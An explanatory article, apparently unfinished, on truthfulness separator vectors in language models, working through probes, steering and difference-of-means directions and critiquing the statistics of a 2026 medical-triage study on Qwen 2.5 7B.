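# Truthfulness separator vectors in language models

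## Hidden states, directions and the triage experiment

A truthfulness separator vector (TSV) is a direction in a language model's activations that separates cases the model handles correctly from cases it gets wrong. The term has been used for two different vectors. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for a vector that is trained on labelled answers and then added to the model's activations, so that truthful answers and hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or unsupported) form separate clusters. Basu and colleagues, in a March 2026 preprint on medical triage, used the term for a much simpler vector, the normalised difference between a model's average activations on real hazards it had reported and on real hazards it had missed.

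The first object is a trained TSV and the second is a mean-difference TSV. Both rely on the same few ideas about how a language model represents text. The mean-difference TSV also depends on the details of one experiment, including the list of phrases that counted as reporting a hazard.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state, or activation, at that layer. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the model from which Basu and colleagues computed their vector, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state. A patient message of 100 tokens therefore produces 2,800 hidden states, or about ten million numbers, before the model starts its answer.

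In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer reads the hidden state, computes an update and adds it to the state. Each layer does this twice, first with an attention step that brings in information from earlier tokens, then with a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The running total is called the residual stream. For example, if a token's state is (2, −1) and a layer adds (0.5, 1), the next layer reads (2.5, 0). This example uses two numbers in place of the actual 3,584. Because the stream is a sum, what an early layer adds can still be present many layers later. A researcher can also add a vector to the stream at any layer.

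Each token in a message has its own hidden state, so representing the whole message with one list of numbers requires reducing many states to one. The two usual ways are to average the states of all the tokens or to use only the last token's state, and they can give quite different results. If three tokens have the states (1, 0), (1, 2) and (4, 1), the average is (2, 1), while the last token's state is (4, 1). In models of this kind, a token receives information only from the tokens before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole message. If a patient mentions chest pain in the final sentence, the average still includes the states of all the earlier tokens, which the model computed without that sentence.

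Where the input text ends also matters. Park and colleagues use the last token of the question and finished answer together, so their method assesses an existing answer. Imran and Chatterjee, in *Persona-Vector Routing*, use the last token of the prompt alone, so they can estimate the risk of a hallucination before the model answers.

### Projection, probes and steering

A direction is a list of numbers with as many entries as a hidden state, scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. The score, or projection, of a hidden state along a direction is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. For the state (4, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the score is 4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.2. The score reduces thousands of numbers to one, which researchers can compare between groups of cases. Imran and Chatterjee compute this score with their hallucination vector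 and feed it to a small classifier that sorts prompts into low and high risk.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point the same way, whatever their size. It is their dot product divided by the lengths of both lists. The state (4, 1) has length 4.12, so its cosine similarity with (0.6, 0.8) is 3.2 / 4.12, or about 0.78. Identical directions have a cosine of 1, perpendicular ones 0 and opposite ones −1. Unlike in two or three dimensions, two random directions in 3,584 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine that typically differs from zero by only about 0.017 (one divided by the square root of 3,584). A cosine of 0.5 between two directions in Qwen is therefore far more than chance would give, though the angle between them is still 60 degrees.

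A linear probe is a classifier that learns a direction from labelled examples. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, which studied image-recognition networks. At each layer, they trained a separate classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the image's class from the hidden state h, where W and b are the numbers the probe learns. For a yes-or-no label, the probe needs only one direction w and one threshold. It computes w · h + b and converts the result to a probability. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because they measure the model without altering it. If a probe is accurate, the information is present at that layer in a form that a linear classifier can pick up, but later layers may not use it.

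They also warned that a probe with too many inputs can fit its training examples without having found anything. The warning applies with some force to the triage study, which has 400 cases and 3,584 numbers per case. With more numbers than cases, a linear classifier can almost always sort the training cases perfectly, even if someone has assigned the labels at random. Only cases that the probe did not see in training can tell a real pattern from a fitted one. Basu and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which means that they trained each probe on four fifths of the cases, scored it on the remaining fifth, and rotated. Their best probe for telling hazardous from benign messages, at layer 23, reached an AUROC of 0.982. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hazard scores above a randomly chosen benign case.)

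Steering changes the hidden state while the model runs. The researcher picks a direction v and a strength alpha, and replaces the hidden state h with h + alpha × v. With alpha = 5, the state (4, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the new state is (7, 5), and its score rises from 3.2 to 8.2. The score always rises by alpha because v has length 1. The effect on the answer is much harder to predict, because every later layer computes its update from the altered state. A direction that separates two groups of cases very well can still be useless as a steering vector.

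### Four kinds of case

The direction's meaning depends on the label the researcher chooses. In triage, two yes-or-no facts describe each case: whether the message contains a real hazard and whether the model reported one. Combining them gives the four cells of a confusion matrix.

| | Model reported a hazard | Model reported none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real hazard | True positive | False negative |
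| No hazard | False positive | True negative |

True positives and false negatives are in the same row because both involve a real hazard. For example, a message about a swelling throat after a new medicine is a true positive if the model answers "call 911" and a false negative if it offers reassurance. "Positive" and "negative" describe the model's output, and "true" and "false" describe whether that output was right.

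Comparing the top row with the bottom row gives a hazard direction, which depends on the messages and the physicians' labels and would be the same whatever the model answered. Basu and colleagues built their TSV by comparing the two groups within the top row. The definitions of these groups differ only in what the model did, but the groups contain different messages, so they will also differ in subject matter if the model tends to miss certain kinds of hazard. Neither group contains statements that are true or false in the ordinary sense, so "truthfulness" here loosely means that the model reported the hazard that was there.

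### The design of the triage study

Basu and colleagues asked whether methods that read a model's internal states can also correct its errors. They tried four methods, one on Steerling-8B and three on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The fourth method combines linear probes with TSV steering.

The Chinese company Alibaba Cloud released the Qwen 2.5 family of models in September 2024, according to the review *LLMs4All* (2025). Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists seven sizes with open weights, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the 7-billion model is in the middle of that range. Open weights matter for this kind of work because researchers need access to the hidden states, which an ordinary chat interface doesn't provide. The 7-billion model is small and now two years old, and Basu and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to other models, scales and tasks.

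The data consist of 400 short messages. A physician wrote 200 of them as vignettes, with labels fixed in advance, and 132 of these contain a hazard. The other 200 are real, de-identified messages from patients in Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Physicians judged only 12 of these to contain a hazard. "Hazard" covers more than emergencies. The 18 categories among the physician's vignettes include anaphylaxis (6 cases), obstetric emergencies (13) and suicide risk (2), but the largest is adherence to prescriptions (16), and two privacy categories total 21.

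Hazards are mostly physician-written and benign cases are mostly real messages, so guessing "hazard" for every physician-written vignette and "benign" for every real message would be right in 320 of the 400 cases. Writing style could therefore account for part of any separation between hazardous and benign messages. The comparison behind the TSV is much less affected, since physician-written vignettes make up 62 of the 65 true positives and 70 of the 79 false negatives.

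In the prompt, the model was a clinical triage assistant for a Medicaid programme, and a care coordinator had shared a patient's message or an encounter note with it. The model had to judge whether the message contained a hazard that required action. If so, it had to recommend a specific action, such as calling 911, contacting a doctor or routine follow-up, and otherwise it had to give reassurance. It answered in free text.

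Basu and colleagues consider the free-text format a strength and cite work on a dispute over medical chatbots to support this. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies when it had to choose one of four letters. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, originally found that five leading models scored 70.1% with patient-style messages and free-text answers, and 63.6% with the exam-style format. They have since softened the preprint's title and added a second study that found the opposite. On the 60 original vignettes, six models scored 78.7% with patient-style messages and free-text answers, 81.8% with the original structured prompt, and 84.4% with a patient-style message and a required choice of letter.

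Free text does not guarantee a fairer measurement. Fraile Navarro and colleagues counted under-triage in 17% of answers to the structured prompt and 50% of free-text answers on the four vignettes that define the original emergency rate. In every free-text failure, the answer recommended same-day care and the graders placed it one level too low. Much of the difficulty is in turning prose back into a category, a step the triage study also requires.

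Basu and colleagues used two keyword lists to decide whether an answer reported a hazard. An answer counted as reporting one if it contained any of thirteen emergency phrases, such as "call 911", "ambulance" and "life-threatening", or any of ten urgent phrases, such as "call your doctor", "same day" and "within 24 hours". All other answers counted as reporting no hazard. Under this rule, Qwen produced 65 true positives, 79 false negatives, 40 false positives and 216 true negatives.

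| Source of message | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Share of hazards reported | Share of benign cases cleared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician-written | 62 | 70 | 22 | 46 | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Real patients | 3 | 9 | 18 | 170 | 25.0% | 90.4% |
| All | 65 | 79 | 40 | 216 | 45.1% | 84.4% |

Sensitivity is the share of hazards reported, and specificity is the share of benign cases cleared. The 25% figure for real messages is based on 12 hazards and could easily be far off, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 59%.

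The overall sensitivity of 45.1% is also less reliable than it looks. The keyword lists include "call your doctor" and "contact your provider" but nothing for an answer that advises someone to contact the patient's healthcare provider. Answers are likely to use that wording because the prompt presents the person asking as a care coordinator. When Basu and colleagues refined the keyword rule to catch such answers, sensitivity rose to 72.9% and missed hazards fell from 79 to 39. By the refined count, the model had recommended action for at least 40 of the 79 hazards first counted as missed, but in words that the original lists did not contain.

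They note that the same rule applies to answers with and without steering, so it does not bias the estimated effect of steering. That seems a reasonable defence of comparing steered and unsteered answers, but a weaker defence of the vector itself. The TSV is computed from two averages, one of which is taken over the 79 false negatives. If half of these are really hazards that the model reported in the third person, the vector may partly separate two ways of phrasing advice.

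## Computing the vector from true positives and false negatives

The mean-difference TSV needs no training. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, compute it with one subtraction and one division. They first have to choose how to sample and label the model's answers, which tokens to average and which layer to use, and each choice can change the vector.

### The recipe in order

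Qwen first answers all 400 messages, using at most 300 tokens per answer. It samples at temperature 1, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities, so a borderline hazard can become a true positive or a false negative by chance. If half of Qwen's possible answers to a message would recommend urgent action, a single answer is equally likely to put the message in either group. Basu and colleagues fixed the random seed, which makes the run repeatable, but the labels still depend partly on chance. Several answers per message would have given a reporting rate for each hazard, but would have taken several times as much computation.

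The keyword lists then label each answer, and the 256 benign cases drop out. This leaves 65 true positives and 79 false negatives.

For each of these cases, Basu and colleagues average the hidden states of all the input tokens, which gives one list of 3,584 numbers per layer. The states come from the prompt alone, so any difference between the two groups exists before Qwen starts its answer.

The average hidden state can also depend on the length of the message. Every prompt contains the same instructions, about fifty words long. If these come before the patient's message, their hidden states are identical in every case and make up a larger share of the average when the message is short. Suppose that 60 instruction tokens average (1, 1) and the message tokens average (6, 6). The overall average is (3, 3) with a 40-token message and (4.5, 4.5) with a 140-token message. The inputs in the triage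 study averaged about 157 tokens, so the instructions could be a large part of them. If Qwen misses more hazards in short messages than in long ones, or the reverse, part of the TSV may reflect length.

Basu and colleagues computed the vector at layer 23 because their hazard probe did best there. That probe sorts hazards from benign messages, so its score doesn't show how well a layer separates reported hazards from missed ones. The margin was also tiny, with an AUROC of 0.9816 at layer 23 and 0.9814 at layer 22, a difference of about seven of the 36,864 possible pairs of a hazard and a benign case. By plain accuracy, layers 20, 21 and 22 did slightly better than layer 23, with 386 correct cases against 385. Still, choosing the layer this way has an advantage. If Basu and colleagues had searched 28 layers for the best TSV, the best result would probably have been partly due to luck.

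The last step is the formula itself:

TSV = (m_TP − m_FN) / ‖m_TP − m_FN‖

Here m_TP is the average of the 65 true positives, m_FN is the average of the 79 false negatives, and the double bars stand for length. The vector points from the missed hazards towards the reported ones. Basu and colleagues cite *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) for this method. They also use the same formula at layer 22 to compute a second vector, which they call a "correction direction", for a separate technique, activation patching.

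*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) computes a difference of means in almost the same way to detect concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and this method is among the best detectors in the paper's comparison. The paper also happens to use 144 examples per concept. It averages over tokens, so long examples have more weight than short ones, while the triage study weights every case equally. More importantly, a language model wrote the positive examples in *AXBENCH* specifically to include the concept, so the intended difference between the groups is known. The triage study groups cases by Qwen's behaviour, and what distinguishes those groups is an open question.

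### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that hidden states have two numbers and that each group has three cases.

| Case | Hidden state | Score along the TSV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positive | (5, 6) | 7.8 |
| True positive | (3, 3) | 4.2 |
| True positive | (7, 6) | 9.0 |
| False negative | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| False negative | (4, 4) | 5.6 |
| False negative | (1, −1) | −0.2 |

The true positives average (5, 5) and the false negatives average (2, 1), so the difference is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), and each score in the table is the dot product of a state with this vector. The average score is 7 for true positives and 2 for false negatives. The gap between these averages always equals the length of the original difference. The separation is imperfect because the missed hazard at (4, 4) scores higher than the reported hazard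 at (3, 3).

Dividing by the length discards the size of the difference, so a difference of (0.03, 0.04) would give the same TSV as (3, 4). Even if the 144 hazards were split into two groups at random, the averages would differ slightly by chance and the formula would return a vector of length 1. The existence of a TSV is therefore not evidence that reported and missed hazards differ inside the model.

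### Fisher's discriminant and logistic regression

The difference of means ignores how the cases spread around their averages. Fisher's discriminant, a statistical method from 1936, takes this into account by multiplying the difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix. This matrix, written Σ, records how much each number varies within the groups and how much each pair of numbers varies together:

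Fisher direction = Σ⁻¹ (m_TP − m_FN)

In the example, the first number has a variance of 3.5 within the groups, the second has a variance of 5, and their covariance is 3.75. Multiplying (3, 4) by the inverse of the covariance matrix gives (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) after scaling to length 1. Fisher's discriminant therefore gives the first number no weight, although true positives average 5 on it and false negatives average 2.

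Once the second number is known, the first adds no information about which group a state belongs to. Within each group, a state that is 1 higher on the second number is on average 0.75 higher on the first. The group averages differ by 4 on the second number, which predicts a difference of 0.75 × 4 = 3 on the first, and this matches the actual difference.

Logistic regression finds the weights that make the observed labels most probable. On the six cases, it gives a direction of about (−0.30, 0.95), which is 54 degrees from the TSV. Unlike the TSV, this direction has a negative weight on the first number, so steering with it would lower that number for missed hazards and move it further from the average for reported hazards.

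| Method | Direction | Gap between group averages | Spread within groups | Gap divided by spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | (0.60, 0.80) | 5.00 | 2.84 | 1.76 |
| Fisher's discriminant | (0, 1) | 4.00 | 2.24 | 1.79 |
| Logistic regression | (−0.30, 0.95) | 2.91 | 1.65 | 1.77 |

The spread is the pooled standard deviation of the scores, and the last column is Cohen's d. Fisher's discriminant has the highest value by construction, but only by a small margin. All three directions wrongly rank (4, 4) above (3, 3). The directions are up to 54 degrees apart yet separate the cases about equally well, so good separation is weak evidence that a researcher has found the direction the model uses.

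The methods agree under some conditions. Fisher's discriminant points the same way as the difference of means if the cases spread equally in all directions, or if the difference lies along one of the covariance matrix's principal axes. Logistic regression agrees with Fisher's discriminant if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance and the data are unlimited. For data that don't meet these conditions, Owen and Roediger (2014) proved only, in *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient*, that the logistic regression weights lie less than 90 degrees from the difference of means, provided that the groups overlap and none of the numbers in a state is redundant. The two directions can therefore still differ widely.

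The best direction depends on what it is used for. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) consider a model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that isn't perpendicular to it. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from the other feature. The tilt helps with classification but makes the result a less accurate estimate of the truth direction. They therefore prefer to estimate the truth direction with the plain difference of means, and apply the inverse covariance only when they classify new cases from the same dataset.

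They also point out that removing each state's component along the difference of means makes the two group averages equal, and that no other direction has this property. No linear predictor can then do better than one that gives every case the same output. In the example, removing the component along (0.6, 0.8) moves both averages to (0.8, −0.6). Removing Fisher's direction leaves averages of 5 and 2 on the first number, a difference that a linear classifier can still use.

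Some experimental evidence also supports this preference. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) compared several probes by reflecting hidden states across the plane perpendicular to each probe's direction, and found that the difference of means had the strongest causal connection to the model's output.

The small number of cases in the triage study is a problem for both alternatives. The 144 cases can vary around their two group averages in at most 142 dimensions, so the 3,584-by-3,584 covariance matrix has no inverse. Fisher's discriminant would require correcting the matrix, and the resulting direction would depend on the correction.

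Logistic regression has a similar problem. If a plane separates the two groups perfectly, as is almost certain here, the weights grow without limit. Marks and Tegmark note that the direction of the weights then approaches the one that leaves the widest margin between the groups, which depends on the few cases closest to the boundary. This blurs a distinction in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which classes maximum-margin classifiers and differences of means as geometric probes and logistic regression as a statistical one. A penalty on large weights, like the one Basu and colleagues used for their hazard probes, keeps the weights finite, but its strength affects their direction. If the penalty is very strong, the weights point almost exactly along the difference of means. Using the difference of means directly avoids having to choose a penalty strength.

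### How the vector depends on the labels

None of these methods can correct a wrong label. The refined parser, the keyword rule that also catches third-person advice, raised the count of hazards Qwen reported from 65 to 105 and cut the count it missed from 79 to 39. For Steerling-8B, the other model in the study, reported hazards rose only from 51 to 62, and false alarms rose from 78 to 85. A broader rule can therefore add errors, but Qwen's original labels for missed hazards, which supply half of the TSV, look seriously wrong.

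The figure of 40 fewer missed hazards is a net change. Suppose for simplicity that the refined parser moved exactly 40 cases from the missed group to the reported group and none the other way. The original false-negative average then mixes 40 hazards that Qwen reported in other words with 39 that it really missed, and the measured difference splits into two parts:

m_TP − m_FN = (39/79) × (m_TP − m_missed) + (40/79) × (m_TP − m_reworded)

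Here m_missed is the average of the 39 hazards that remain missed, and m_reworded is the average of the 40 relabelled ones. If the relabelled cases resemble the other true positives, m_reworded equals m_TP and its term becomes zero. The measured difference is then 39/79, or about half, of the true difference.

Halving the length of the difference doesn't change the ideal direction, because the formula divides by the length. In the six-case example, moving (4, 4) to the true positives increases the length from 5 to 6.5 but changes the direction only slightly, from (0.60, 0.80) to (0.58, 0.81).

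With real data, however, each average also contains random error, which obscures a shorter true difference more easily. The squared length of this error is proportional to 1/65 + 1/79 = 0.028 for the original groups and to 1/105 + 1/39 = 0.035 for the refined ones. The refined labels would make the error about 12% longer but the true difference about twice as long, so the ratio of true difference to error would be about 1.8 times as large. In thousands of dimensions, random error is nearly perpendicular to the true difference, so if the refined labels gave a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to the true direction, the original labels would give one with a cosine of about 0.59.

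The damage is worse if the relabelled cases differ systematically from the other true positives. The prompt's hidden states are computed before Qwen writes its answer, but the form of the message may predict the answer's wording. Qwen might respond to a coordinator's note about a patient with advice to contact the patient's provider, and to a message in the patient's own words with "call your doctor". The TSV would then partly separate notes from patients' messages. If this difference were equal in length to the difference between reported and missed hazards, and perpendicular to it, the TSV would point about 46 degrees away from the intended direction.

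Basu and colleagues report the refined sensitivity but do not report a TSV computed from the refined labels. They have published their code, the model outputs and the physician-written vignettes, which include 132 of the 144 hazards. Other researchers could therefore relabel the answers and measure the angle between the old and new vectors.

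## Measuring the separation with AUROC and Cohen's d

A mean-difference TSV can be computed for any two groups of cases, so evidence of a real difference between them has to come from their scores along it. Basu and colleagues report that the 65 true positives tend to score higher than the 79 false negatives, with an AUROC of 0.814 and a Cohen's d of 0.97. These two numbers are less consistent with each other than they should be. Both may also be too high, because the scores probably come from the same cases used to build the vector.

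### Two ways to measure separation

The AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one true positive and one false negative, in which the true positive scores higher. In the six-case example, the true positives score 7.8, 4.2 and 9.0, and the false negatives score 0.6, 5.6 and −0.2. The true positive scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, all except 4.2 against 5.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.889. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random direction gives 0.5 on average.

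AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of true statements that score above a threshold against the share of false statements that do, as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The area equals the share of pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true one scores higher, so the AUROC doesn't depend on any particular threshold.

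A tie counts as half a correct pair. When the score is a yes-or-no output, many pairs tie, and the AUROC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. For Qwen's triage answers, this average is (0.451 + 0.844) / 2 = 0.648.

Basu and colleagues' main result is a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a probe detects hazards from Qwen's activations and how well Qwen's answers do. They subtract Qwen's sensitivity (0.451) from the probe's AUROC (0.982), but these are different metrics. The gap is 33 points when both are measured by AUROC. It is about 52 points when both are measured by sensitivity, if the probe's scores are roughly normal and its threshold gives the same specificity as Qwen's answers.

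Cohen's d is the difference between the two group averages divided by the pooled standard deviation:

d = (average of true positives − average of false negatives) / s

s² = ((n₁ − 1) s₁² + (n₂ − 1) s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the scores within each group. In the example, the averages are 7 and 2 and the variances are 6.24 and 9.88. The pooled variance is 8.06, its square root is 2.84, and d is 5 / 2.84, or 1.76.

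AUROC uses only the order of the scores, while Cohen's d also uses their size. If the highest score in the example were 29 instead of 9, the order would be the same and the AUROC would still be 8/9. The difference between the averages would more than double, from 5 to 11.7, but the pooled standard deviation would more than triple, from 2.8 to 9.7. Cohen's d would fall from 1.76 to 1.20, even though the only change was that one true statement scored further above the false ones.

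Separation along a difference of means can help predict how reliably steering works. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and found that steering worked more reliably on sets whose positive and negative examples were further apart along the steering direction. This is a correlation across datasets, so a particular direction may separate the examples well and still fail to steer.

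### Converting d into an AUROC

If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same variance σ², either measure determines the other. Let X be the score of a random true positive and Y the score of a random false negative. Their averages differ by dσ. The difference X − Y is also normal, with mean dσ and variance 2σ², because the variances of independent quantities add. The AUROC is the probability that X − Y is above zero:

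AUROC = P(X − Y > 0) = Φ(dσ / (σ√2)) = Φ(d/√2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution: Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For the six-case example, Φ(1.76/√2) is 0.893, very close to the actual AUROC of 0.889, though with only nine pairs this is partly luck.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same relation under a weaker condition in *HalluTracer*, a method for predicting false answers before a model writes them. Only the difference X − Y has to be normal. The two groups may have different variances, as long as the pooled variance is their unweighted average.

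### The reported numbers

An AUROC of 0.814 means that the true positive scored higher than the missed hazard in about 4,180 of the 5,135 possible pairs. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal variance, the best single threshold would classify about 74% of the hazards correctly, compared with 55% for labeling every hazard as missed.

The formula converts the reported d of 0.97 into an AUROC of only 0.754. To give 0.814, d would have to be about 1.26.

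Sampling error is a poor explanation for this mismatch. Although the reported 95% confidence interval for the AUROC (0.738 to 0.887) includes 0.754, both measures come from the same 144 scores, so an unusual sample would move them in the same direction. If the scores were normal with equal variance, the two estimates would typically differ by about 0.01 in a sample of this size, but they differ by 0.06.

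Unequal variances don't explain it either. Cohen's d gives slightly more weight to the false negatives because there are more of them, whereas the relation in *HalluTracer* weights the groups equally. Even if all the variance were in one group, a d of 0.97 would correspond to an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.76.

Skew alone could explain the reported AUROC. Suppose both groups follow the same exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side, but one group is shifted up by 0.97 standard deviations. The AUROC is then 1 − ½e^(−0.97), or 0.81, almost exactly the reported value. A few extreme scores could have the same effect, as in the example with the score of 29.

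Message length is one possible source of both. The fixed instructions' share of the average hidden state is inversely proportional to the total length, so a few very short messages could have extreme scores. A histogram of the 144 scores would show whether any are extreme, but Basu and colleagues give only the summary numbers. They also don't give their formula for d, so a different choice of standard deviation is another possible explanation.

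### Scoring the cases that built the vector

A direction separates the cases used to compute it better than it separates new ones. In the triage study, each true positive contributes 1/65 of its group's average and each false negative contributes 1/79. The vector therefore tilts slightly towards each true positive and away from each false negative, including the peculiarities of each message. These small tilts mostly cancel in two dimensions but can add up in thousands.

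In an extreme example, six cases have hidden states of length 1 that are all perpendicular to one another, and three cases are assigned to each group at random. The difference of means gives every member of the first group a score of 0.41 and every member of the second a score of −0.41. The AUROC is therefore 1 for every possible assignment, even though the labels are random. A seventh case whose hidden state is perpendicular to the other six scores 0.

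Real hidden states are correlated, so the effect is smaller. Its size follows from the group sizes and the covariance of the states. The calculation below is approximate and isn't in Basu and colleagues' paper.

Suppose that the labels are random, so both groups come from the same distribution. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along the principal axes of the hidden states. The difference between the two group averages is then pure sampling error:

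1. Its expected squared length is (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) × (λ₁ + λ₂ + …). The gap between the groups' average scores equals the length of this difference.
2. The error tends to point along axes with high variance, in proportion to that variance. The variance of the scores along the resulting vector is therefore about (λ₁² + λ₂² + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …).
3. Dividing the squared gap by this variance gives d² ≈ PR × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

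PR is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions in which the states vary. If the variance is equal along k axes and zero along the rest, PR is k. If there are two axes with variances of 9 and 1, PR is 100/82, or 1.2, since nearly all the variation is along one of them. Taking the square root gives the d that random labels produce:

d ≈ √(PR × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

With 65 and 79 cases, 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ is 0.028, so a participation ratio of about 34 gives a d of 0.97. A ratio of about 57 gives a d of 1.26, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.814. Both ratios are much smaller than 3,584, the number of values in each hidden state.

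The reported separation also limits how high the ratio can be. At a ratio of 142, random labels alone would give a d of about 2.0, twice the reported value. The ratio for these messages is therefore unlikely to be much above 34 to 57, but it could be much lower.

A similar argument gives an estimate of the vector's d on new cases. The true difference and the sampling error are nearly perpendicular, so the squared d on the original cases is the squared true d plus the squared d from chance. Because the vector points partly along the error, its d on new cases is only the squared true d divided by the original d. For a ratio of 20, the original d is 0.97 and its square is 0.94. Chance contributes 0.56 of that square, which leaves 0.38 for the squared true d, so the d on new cases is 0.38 / 0.97 = 0.39.

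| Participation ratio | d from random labels | AUROC from random labels | AUROC on new cases, if d was 0.97 on the original ones | AUROC on new cases, if AUROC was 0.814 on the original ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 34 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The last two columns assume equal variance along the effective dimensions and roughly normal scores. They differ because the two reported measures disagree. The vector could separate new hazards nearly as well as the original ones, or hardly at all, depending on an unpublished quantity.

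This matters only if the 0.814 was measured on the same cases used to build the vector, which seems likely. Basu and colleagues say they cross-validated their hazard probes but don't mention doing anything similar for the TSV. They also describe the vector as the difference between averages over 65 true positives and 79 false negatives, which together are all the hazards in the study. They knew the risk of testing on the same cases, since in their Steerling-8B experiment they left out each case when choosing which concepts to steer for it. Their released code should show whether they did anything comparable here.

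### A ceiling from the refined labels

The refined keyword rule gives another reason to doubt the AUROC of 0.814. Suppose again that the rule moves 40 of the 79 missed hazards to the reported group, and that these 40 are the same kind of case as the 65 original true positives. A true positive should then score higher than one of the 40 only half the time. Even if it scored higher than all of the remaining 39 missed hazards, the AUROC on new cases could be at most (39 + 20) / 79, or 0.747.

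The reported AUROC of 0.814 is above this ceiling, although the lower end of its confidence interval, 0.738, is just below it. The vector is supposed to rank hazards by whether Qwen recommended action, and such a ranking would exceed the ceiling only by chance. One explanation is that scoring the original cases inflated the AUROC. Another, which could also be true, is that the 40 relabelled hazards differ from the other true positives, in which case the vector partly reflects how Qwen words its advice.

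### The d of 1.39 at layer 22

Basu and colleagues also report a Cohen's d of 1.39 at layer 22. In their discussion, they describe it as a divergence between the hidden states of true positives and false negatives, but their methods and results table show that it measures something else.

The 1.39 comes from the logit lens, a technique that multiplies an intermediate hidden state by the model's output matrix, skipping the remaining layers. This ranks all 152,064 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary by how likely each would be to come next. Basu and colleagues applied the technique to the last token of each prompt and recorded the ranks of six hazard words: "911", "emergency", "ambulance", "urgent", "danger" and "hospital". The 1.39 measures how much these ranks differ between the two groups.

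| Layer | Average rank, true positives | Average rank, false negatives | Cohen's d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 118,576 | 118,768 | 0.28 |
| 14 | 105,586 | 105,832 | 0.66 |
| 22 | 103,081 | 103,984 | 1.39 |
| 27 | 13,380 | 16,370 | 1.37 |

At layer 22, the groups differ by 903 places, or 0.6% of the vocabulary, and the hazard words rank in the bottom third in both groups. Cohen's d is large only because ranks vary little within each group, with a standard deviation of about 650 places. At the last layer, the difference and the standard deviation are both more than three times as large, so d is almost the same.

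The 1.39 and the TSV's 0.97 therefore measure different quantities. They come from different layers and different tokens (the last token in one case, the average over all tokens in the other), and only the 0.97 is based on scores along a difference of means.

The 1.39 is better evidence in one respect, because Basu and colleagues specified the six words instead of fitting a direction to the 144 cases, so the inflation described above doesn't apply. For a fixed quantity, random labels would give a d between about −0.33 and 0.33 in 95% of samples. Picking the layer with the largest d out of 28 raises this limit somewhat, but not close to 1.39. So the hidden states of reported and missed hazards very probably differ before Qwen starts its answer.

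The meaning of this difference is less clear, because all six words also occur in the keyword phrases that decide whether an answer counts as reporting a hazard. A prompt whose last hidden state leans towards "emergency" or "ambulance" is therefore more likely to lead to an answer that contains those words, and the parser counts that answer as a true positive. This link between internal state and output is real, but it would exist even if the model advised equally urgent action in both groups and only the vocabulary differed.

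### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary from sample to sample. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the existing cases, with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. Repeating this many times produces a range of results, and the middle 95% form the confidence interval. Basu and colleagues used 1,000 resamples for the AUROC of the TSV.

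If the vector and its scores stay fixed, each resample draws only from cases used to fit the vector, and their scores are already too favourable. The interval shows how much the AUROC would vary across other samples with equally favourable scores, but it can't show that the scores are too favourable.

The reported interval seems to treat the scores as given and leave out any uncertainty about the vector itself. Hanley and McNeil's standard 1982 formula, which also treats the scores as given, yields 0.742 to 0.886 for an AUROC of 0.814 with 65 and 79 cases, close to the published limits of 0.738 and 0.887. Properly held-out scores would give an interval of about the same width, so this match doesn't show how Basu and colleagues obtained the scores.

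Recomputing the vector in each resample and scoring that same resample would be no better, because a case that appears three times pulls the vector towards itself three times as strongly. The usual remedy is to score only the cases left out of the resample, about 37% of the total.

### Held-out scores

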